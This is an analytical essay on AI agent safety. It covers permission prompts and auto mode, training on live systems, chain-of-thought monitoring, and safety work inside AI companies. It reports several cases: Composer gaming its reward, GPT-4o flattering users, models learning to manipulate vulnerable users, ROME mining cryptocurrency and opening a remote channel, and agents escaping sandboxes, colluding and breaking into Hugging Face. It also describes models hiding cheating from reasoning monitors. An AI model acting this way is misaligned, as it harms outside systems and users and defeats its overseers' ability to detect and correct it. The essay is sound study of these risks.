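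Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. A fast first stage missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

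Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts and "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully. Auto mode began as harm reduction, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

Anthropic justified the change with evidence that few people review commands carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, which is weak evidence on its own because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

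Other research supports the idea of approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. The reports don't show how often agents work without approval and damage nothing, so they can't establish how much approval would have helped. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the folders opened to them, a problem that permissions alone don't solve.

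*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found people much more alert. Participants who relied on approval prompts refused 60% of the actions that exceeded their task. In a randomised sample of 94 people, permission policies that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than prompts did, and 19 points less than an automatic mode. Prompts therefore blocked about 6 points more than the automatic mode, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

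Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Participants in the experiment each saw about seven excessive actions, which may have put them on guard, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among many harmless actions. Real work is more like Anthropic's study in that respect. But its testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the study may underestimate how careful people are with a system they depend on.

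Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier tasks may have preferred manual approval. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an average session.

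Auto mode made less difference to prompt injection, because the newest models already resisted it well. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts switched off and no other safeguards. An automatic reviewer helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Even at a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents could expect to hijack about nine.

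### Who followed the advice on OpenClaw?

Anthropic can change a setting for most of its users at once, but nobody can do this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email, calendars and food delivery. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it and first called it Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the number of copies visible on the public internet grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week in January 2026.

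OpenClaw's users could find plenty of safety advice. The project's documentation recommended connecting to the assistant remotely through an encrypted tunnel rather than exposing it directly to the internet. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends giving the assistant a separate account without administrator rights, running it on an isolated or virtual machine, and checking the security settings after every update. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 543 security suggestions from 315 Reddit comments in which users advised one another on matters such as protecting passwords, supervising the agent and keeping it off the public internet.

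Many people did not follow the advice. Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies on January 31, though most required a secret token for access. The security company SecurityScorecard soon found more than 40,000. It judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, and attackers could have taken over the computers running 12,812 installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The developers had released fixes on January 29, but Techzine reported that most copies were older versions.

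The default setting may have caused some of the exposure. SecurityScorecard reported that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network unless the user changed this, while Censys described the default as local access only. If SecurityScorecard was right, some people exposed their assistant just by keeping the default, and the advice could help only those who read it and acted on it.

By late March there were about 500,000 copies on the public internet, and attackers could directly take over some 15,000 of them, according to figures collected in *ASTELD* (2026). The exploitable share had fallen from almost a third to about 3%, but the number of exploitable copies had risen slightly because many more people were running the software. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may use different methods. Safety advice would be responsible for the increase only if it had led more people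 to install OpenClaw. There is no sign that it did, and OpenClaw spread because people found it useful.

Internet scans cannot show what share of users followed the advice, because a properly hidden copy doesn't appear in them. Configuration files are a better sample, though a small one. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined files that people had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, including 50 from real installations. None of the 50 used a sandbox or restricted which commands the agent could run, although 31 required a password or similar check to connect. People who publish these files may not be typical, but the result suggests that few users adopted the strongest precautions.

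A sandbox can stop an agent from doing what its owner installed it to do, which is a bigger inconvenience than a password. So few users adopt sandboxes that their r in the break-even formula is close to zero.

### Did safer defaults lead users to grant more autonomy?

Some economists suspect that naloxone makes drug users less careful, and auto mode might have a similar effect on programmers. They might give the agent longer tasks or access to more important systems because they expect the checker to catch its mistakes.

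Users were already granting agents more autonomy before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though a typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models don't fully explain it.

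Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. This is plausible, but people who keep using the product for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

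By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had also written standing rules to approve certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so the new default restored a check that many users had removed.

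The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk compensation would cancel the benefit. Suppose a quarter of sessions had no prompts and users in the rest refused 60% of dangerous actions, as in the preregistered experiment. About 55% of dangerous actions would then have gone ahead. If auto mode misses 17%, agents would have to attempt more than three times as many dangerous actions for the same number to go ahead. With the refusal and block rates from Anthropic's study of testers, they would have to attempt about eight times as many.

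Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far less than a tripling. However, these customers chose the mode, and the amount of code is a poor measure of danger. One mistake in a system that serves customers can do more harm than hundreds in a test project, and Anthropic has not published data on whether auto mode leads people to use the agent on more sensitive systems. It still recommends that users personally review important changes to such systems. On present evidence, the default probably reduced harm in Claude Code, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agent runs for longer.

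The evidence is weaker for work other than coding. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, although its published data cover only Claude Code. An email can't be recalled once an agent has sent it, whereas programmers can test an agent's code and usually restore an earlier version.

Agents also reached a much larger public that autumn. CNA reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. On December 2 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A Dot connected to someone's inbox has all three properties in Meta's rule, so by that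 rule it should act only under supervision.

It is too early to say whether built-in safeguards persuaded these people to give an agent access to their accounts or they would have done so anyway for the convenience. Companies could find out by randomly assigning new users different default settings, then comparing which accounts they connect, how much they let the agent do alone and how often something goes wrong.

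## Reinforcement learning on live systems

Permission prompts and default settings protect people from an agent after its training is finished. During reinforcement learning the model is still changing, and nobody has reviewed the version that the next round will produce. Developers of coding models mostly do this training in simulated environments, but two practices connect it to live systems. One is rewarding a model according to how real users respond to it, which mainly puts those users at risk. The other is letting an agent train on computers that can reach real networks, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. An agent that reaches the internet can damage the systems of people who have never used it.

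### Training on users' responses

Cursor sells a code editor with AI built in, and trains its Composer models on the responses of its own users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Programmers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the programmers' responses into rewards.
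3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, looking for ways in which it has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

Only the tests can stop a bad update from reaching the public. If they miss a fault, users encounter it within hours, and their reactions help train the next version.

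Cursor measured the benefit by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It would have ended up editing code far less often, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

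Jackson and colleagues accept that reward-gaming is a bigger risk in live training, but they argue that it is also harder to sustain. Users trying to finish a job notice when the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that nobody finds for six months can earn the same reward as good code.

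Users may also reward the fault itself, as they did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

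OpenAI, unlike Cursor, had more than five hours to review its update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline tests still missed the problem. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none that explicitly mentioned flattery, and some of them felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a comparison test had preferred it, but such a test can't catch a fault that users like.

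Researchers had already seen a more worrying version of this in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out bad responses with another model during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

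The GPT-4o episode confirmed that user ratings can teach a model to please people at their own expense. The flattery was so widespread that ordinary users complained within days, so the episode did not confirm that models learn to target vulnerable people. Neither OpenAI's account nor Cursor's describes such targeting, but averages across all users would probably not reveal it. Later work has given more support to the warning about filters. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that models put under enough pressure to stop planning to cheat learn to hide the plan.

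### Training agents on connected computers

To train an agent, a developer gives the model a task, a computer and some tools. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights and repeats this with new tasks. A full safety review normally comes much later, when the developer is considering a release. But the agent acts on a real machine during each attempt, so it can do damage before the grader scores that attempt. If the grader looks only at the result, a forbidden shortcut that works earns a reward, and the model becomes more likely to take it again.

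*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident at Alibaba during the training of ROME, an agent for programming and similar tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration mistake, but when it compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed internal networks, opened a remote-access channel to an outside machine and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

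The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't report how many incidents there were or whether they became more common as training went on. It is also hard to see how mining could have earned the agent any reward. The incidents are better evidence that agents can take unauthorised actions during training than that training taught ROME to take them.

In response, the team created training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent handling them safely. This training may make the model less likely to attempt a breakout, but it won't block an attempt. An ordinary firewall that worked independently of the training caught ROME.

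### Did the Hugging Face breach arise in training?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a test application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

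METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

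Impossible tasks played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it. They kept attacking Hugging Face, which had no effect on their scores.

The agents had started behaving this way in training two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report.

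| Date in 2026 | Setting | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Training | An agent with a task it could not complete offline tries to reach the internet and fails |
| May 12 | Training | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Training and other research | Agents reach the internet, and some use other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face |
| June 26 | Testing | Agents gain administrator control of an internal software service |
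| July 4 | Testing | The agents' activity makes the service crash |
| July 7 | Testing | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Testing | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Testing | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and uncover the intrusion |

OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that cheating of this kind had become more common. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased, although the overall rate stayed about the same.

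The breach occurred in testing, but training had probably encouraged the behaviour that led to it. OpenAI says more cautiously that the rewards "may have contributed". Cheating became more frequent during training, but this does not show how the model would have behaved in July without those rewards. The claim also depends on OpenAI's account of the training, its safeguards and its planned repairs, which METR and Redwood did not check. They had agreed to cover only one week in July and the agents' behaviour during the attack.

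The tests also involved something close to risk compensation. OpenAI switched off the protections it uses in its products and relied on the sandbox to contain the models. In later experiments, the instructions and controls from those products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. If leaving them out multiplied the attempts by 100, the sandbox had to stop 99% of them to offset the increase. OpenAI had a separate reason for leaving out some of the protections, since filters that block hacking would have hidden the ability it was trying to measure.

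### Precautions and their costs

These cases support six precautions for developers who train on live systems anyway.

| Precaution | Who follows it | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate training from real networks | OpenAI, more strictly since the breach | Engineering work, paused research and fewer realistic tasks |
| Delay updates | Not Cursor, which may update every five hours | Older feedback makes training less reliable |
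| Test each version on measures outside the reward | Cursor before every update, and OpenAI before releasing GPT-4o | Tests miss faults that nobody thought to look for |
| Keep an old version to return to | OpenAI, which used it for GPT-4o | It can't undo harm that has already happened |
| Monitor training runs | OpenAI for its more capable models, and Cursor for trends such as editing rates | Computing power and staff on call |
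| Disclose failures | Alibaba's team, Cursor, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at least in part | Embarrassment, and details that attackers could use |

Isolation failed at OpenAI because the sandboxes had one exception, an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. OpenAI now bars its riskiest research from direct or indirect internet access, and has put independent barriers around both the sandbox and the wider cluster, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to break isolation. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy while it made changes and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI calls the cost significant but gives no figure.

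Waiting a week between updates gives a developer more time for testing but may also result in more reward-gaming to find. Cursor updates quickly partly so that the model it trains is the same version that produced the feedback. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's data makes it more likely that a behaviour will be pushed beyond the point where it helps users. Giving each new version to a small share of users first would limit the number of people exposed without making the feedback as old.

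OpenAI has expanded monitoring more than any other precaution. Before the breach it monitored many of its most advanced training runs, but not the tests in which the agents broke out. It now requires another AI system to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

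Better monitors alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had the information but no clear rule about who should halt a run and when. It missed opportunities to act before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

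### A flat rule about written reasoning

Many AI safety researchers would rather tell developers never to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning than advise them on how to do so more safely. Models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act, and when they intend to cheat, they often say so openly there. *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cheating far better than one that sees only actions and answers, even when the monitor is a weaker model than the one it checks.

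The OpenAI researchers also tried penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. Mild pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under stronger pressure the models learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning and went on cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, generalises this into a rule that developers should not train on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour.

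A flat rule against penalising reasoning is more practical than a conditional one, "don't penalise reasoning, but if you do, do it gently", though the conditional version seems to fit the evidence. A developer who followed the conditional rule would have trouble knowing when gentle pressure had become too strong, because the usual sign of trouble is a model that writes about cheating, and too much pressure removes that sign. The flat rule also gives up little, since developers can still read the reasoning, raise alerts and stop a run.

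Google broke the rule by accident and measured the damage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

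If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in open discussion is therefore a very misleading measure of how the model's behaviour changed. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Both results come from a small experiment that was not part of any Google product, so the size of the effect may differ in a full training run.

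Other companies have broken the rule too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already found and fixed a separate, much smaller error. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Google's result is worse, perhaps because its penalty targeted what the model had to stop mentioning.

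The accidents seem to have been easy to prevent. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed Anthropic's larger error in a few hours, and that a process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, which a few employees could do by themselves. One method is to check 100 random examples of what the reward system receives. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is above 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's smaller error affected at most one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Developers can look for rare errors automatically by changing the reasoning in many examples and checking whether the reward changes.

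Following the rule perfectly would still not guarantee honest reasoning. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated, but the models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Greenblatt suspects that such spillover has made Anthropic's models less open than OpenAI's, and that it matters more than the accidents Redwood criticised.

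### What made disclosure possible

The companies that broke the rule against penalising reasoning could disclose it without much harm to themselves. The rule is simple enough that a developer can tell whether it has broken it, and a breach harms no one outside the company. Google's example came from an experiment, so publishing it did not cast doubt on a product. Anthropic, as Redwood points out, had not relied much on its models' reasoning to argue that they were safe, so admitting the error did little to weaken that argument.

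Outside reviewers also helped. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its disclosure, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood also praised Anthropic's openness while criticising its mistakes, which gives other developers some reason to expect credit for honesty. But all these companies chose what to reveal, and nobody knows how many accidents went unnoticed or unreported.

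OpenAI had much less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, because Hugging Face announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21. The unauthorised behaviour in training became public later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. People inside the company had seen some of it at the time. If the agents had never broken into another company's systems, OpenAI would have been under little pressure to tell anyone.

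## Safety staff inside a careless AI company

Employees can see a danger long before outsiders do, as some at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, but still lack the power to stop the work. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked what a handful of worried employees could achieve in an even less promising workplace, a company that barely listens to them.

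### Ten employees and 3% of the computing power

Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of caution:

- In the "safety case" regime, a company is so careful that if every developer did the same, overall risk would be very low. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if they try hard to defeat its precautions.
- A rushed but reasonable company takes the risk seriously, but competition leaves it little time for precautions.
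- A rushed and unreasonable company is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- A developer in an existential war would accept a very large risk from its own AI, because it considers defeat just as bad.

The ten employees work for a rushed and unreasonable company. They worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, while the company says it cares about AI risk but does little about it. Like many startups, it lets people begin projects without asking, so the ten have some freedom but very little influence. The company will keep them only as long as that is easier than firing them.

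Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines that the ten staff members get 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't make other teams' work harder, because the company will undo any that do. Within these limits, the ten can collect evidence of danger, put precautions in place and research how to make models more trustworthy.

Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people inside a careless company could substantially reduce the risk, especially with help from the larger number of concerned people outside it. If the company is ahead of its rivals, he suggests that more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize safety research it can adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are about equally advanced, he thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research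 for the public good to others. In both cases, the ten are looking for precautions that a committed developer will tolerate.

### Is anything useful that convenient?

Readers of the post doubted that such precautions exist. A commenter called Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, because large software systems are complicated and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Rohin later allowed one possible exception, reviewing the company's own use of its AI after the fact, ideally alongside analysis the company wanted anyway.

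The commenters also disagreed about the 3%. Ten people make up 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure argued that the ten could get more than their share by justifying some of their requests on several grounds, such as using models for forecasting or advice. Rohin started from the same 1% but lowered it to 0.3%, because safety teams need less computing power than teams that build models, and because the company presumably considers their work less useful. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" safety team, a promise it then failed to keep.

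The gap between 3% and 0.3% is a less serious problem than convenience, since Rohin agreed that a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Some useful measures pass Shlegeris's test. For example, a few employees could set up a check for accidental training on a model's reasoning by themselves. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is very inconvenient, because it can halt other teams' work. The company adopted it only after the breach, and ten people without influence probably couldn't have imposed it.

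Other commenters pointed out ways the ten might lose even their limited freedom. A company can keep teams from knowing about each other's work, so the ten never learn about the riskiest projects. It can stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause trouble. If AI automates most of the research, a few trusted people might run the most dangerous project in secret. Collecting evidence of danger could also fail, because a careless company has a reason to stop employees from publishing it.

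Shlegeris's figure of ten now looks too low for the leading companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement in which AI workers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Signing also took only a few minutes, whereas Shlegeris's ten would spend their careers on the problem. Nobody has counted how many people do that at each company.

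### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's who helped develop the ten-person scenario, later placed it in a wider framework. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) orders five plans by how much political will each requires.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled progress |
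| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

According to the abstract, Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Plan D is essentially the ten-person scenario. In Plan C, the company's leaders are willing to use up their lead on safety and would then hand much of the remaining work to AI systems, even if the arrangement is a little "janky".

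Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, based on how likely and how dangerous each scenario is. For example, using invented probabilities, if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, research that removed the entire 7% risk of takeover in that scenario would lower the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points (5% × 7%). If Plan D has a 40% chance, research that cut the risk there from 50% to 45% would lower the overall risk by 2 points (40% × 5%).

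This is a good argument for preparing for bad scenarios, but the calculation treats their probabilities as fixed, and campaigners try to change them. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 3.4 points (5% × 68%), more than the research on Plan D achieved in the example. Whether that is a better use of someone's time depends on how hard international cooperation is to bring about, which nobody can estimate well. Greenblatt's ranking is therefore most useful to people with technical skills who have little influence over governments.

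### When a company trades usefulness for safety

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris explained in 2026 the model of company behaviour that had guided much of this thinking. In this model, a developer has to choose between making its AI more useful and making it safer, and will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can either invent precautions that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more, which in the extreme case could mean not training or releasing a model.

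The model works well for a rushed but reasonable developer, which shares the adviser's concerns and wants the most safety for the resources it spends. It can also work for a developer that doesn't share those concerns. Suppose valuable employees threaten to quit, and the developer agrees in response to spend up to a set amount of resources on safety measures. If the employees choose the measures, they will pick the ones they believe reduce risk most. Because they work there, they can also check whether the company keeps the agreement.

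The model fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently. A developer that wants to satisfy angry but poorly informed staff will do whatever calms them most cheaply. One that needs a good report from outside assessors will concentrate on what the assessors can defend to their own audience. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Measure | Slows the company by | Cuts risk by |
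|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on the company's own AI agents | 2% | 10% |
| More staff to investigate alerts | 3% | 8% |
| A well-publicised outside review | 1% | 1% |

If informed employees decide how to use a 5% slowdown, they choose the checks and the extra staff, which together cut the risk by about 17% (1 − 0.90 × 0.92). A developer that only has to impress the public chooses the review, which cuts the risk by 1%. Persuading that developer to accept a 10% slowdown might only lead to more reviews, so slowing down more wouldn't necessarily make development safer.

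Shlegeris doubts that a regulatory limit on risk will solve this. He expects AI companies to run perhaps a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks governments that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than debate whether to allow 10% or 20%. He would therefore distrust an official assessment that a company had met a risk limit. He suggests that people either steer a company's desire to look safe towards measures that work, or campaign for specific measures, judging each by its cost and how likely the company is to accept it.

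*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under a voluntary agreement with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must each form an internal team to monitor safety and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They face no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An internal team that the government has asked for is harder to ignore than ten volunteers. But a company could staff the team with people who never object and still appear to outsiders to be keeping the agreement.

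Shlegeris still thinks that a few employees using techniques that need few resources may be an important source of safety. But he is now "less into this theory of change" than when he wrote about the ten, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He also worries that taking the companies' point of view for so long led him to think too much about what people with weak influence can do. This concession is important because a researcher who spends years looking for precautions a careless company will accept may stop asking whether the company should be careless, even when the research is sound.

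### Ellen's argument against safety jobs

Remmelt Ellen thinks technical safety researchers should not work at these companies at all. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, written in early 2024 about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Ellen gives four reasons:

1. Engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to the outside world so quickly that safety researchers can't catch up.
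2. Safety research also helps companies build and sell more capable AI, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire people to create them.
3. Competition changes what companies tell their staff to do, and long hours among well-paid colleagues distort the staff's judgement.
4. Safety work makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

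The last of these is safety-washing. Ellen's reasons fit the break-even formulas quite closely. If researchers can't catch up, r is close to zero, so even slight side effects make their work harmful. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first reason.

Some support for it comes from people who know the companies well. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Boaz Barak's intuition that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes two senior safety researchers at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger said that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and Samuel Marks said that researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

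But safety research can fall behind and still do some good. A needle exchange can prevent infections while an epidemic grows, and a safety team can likewise reduce the risk from each model while total risk rises. Ellen would need to show that safety research on the most capable models is bound to fail, or that partial success has no value. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody should rely on this research to make superintelligence safe.

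The second reason is stronger than the replies to it suggest. The ten employees can use only measures that don't make anyone's work harder, and a company most welcomes measures that improve the product. One commenter on Shlegeris's post recommended measures of this kind. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, makes the agent safer but may also help customers produce more code. The strength of this reason depends on how much the safety staff speed up the company. The effect may be small at a company with thousands of other engineers, but it would be larger if a safety team solved a problem that had been holding back a product.

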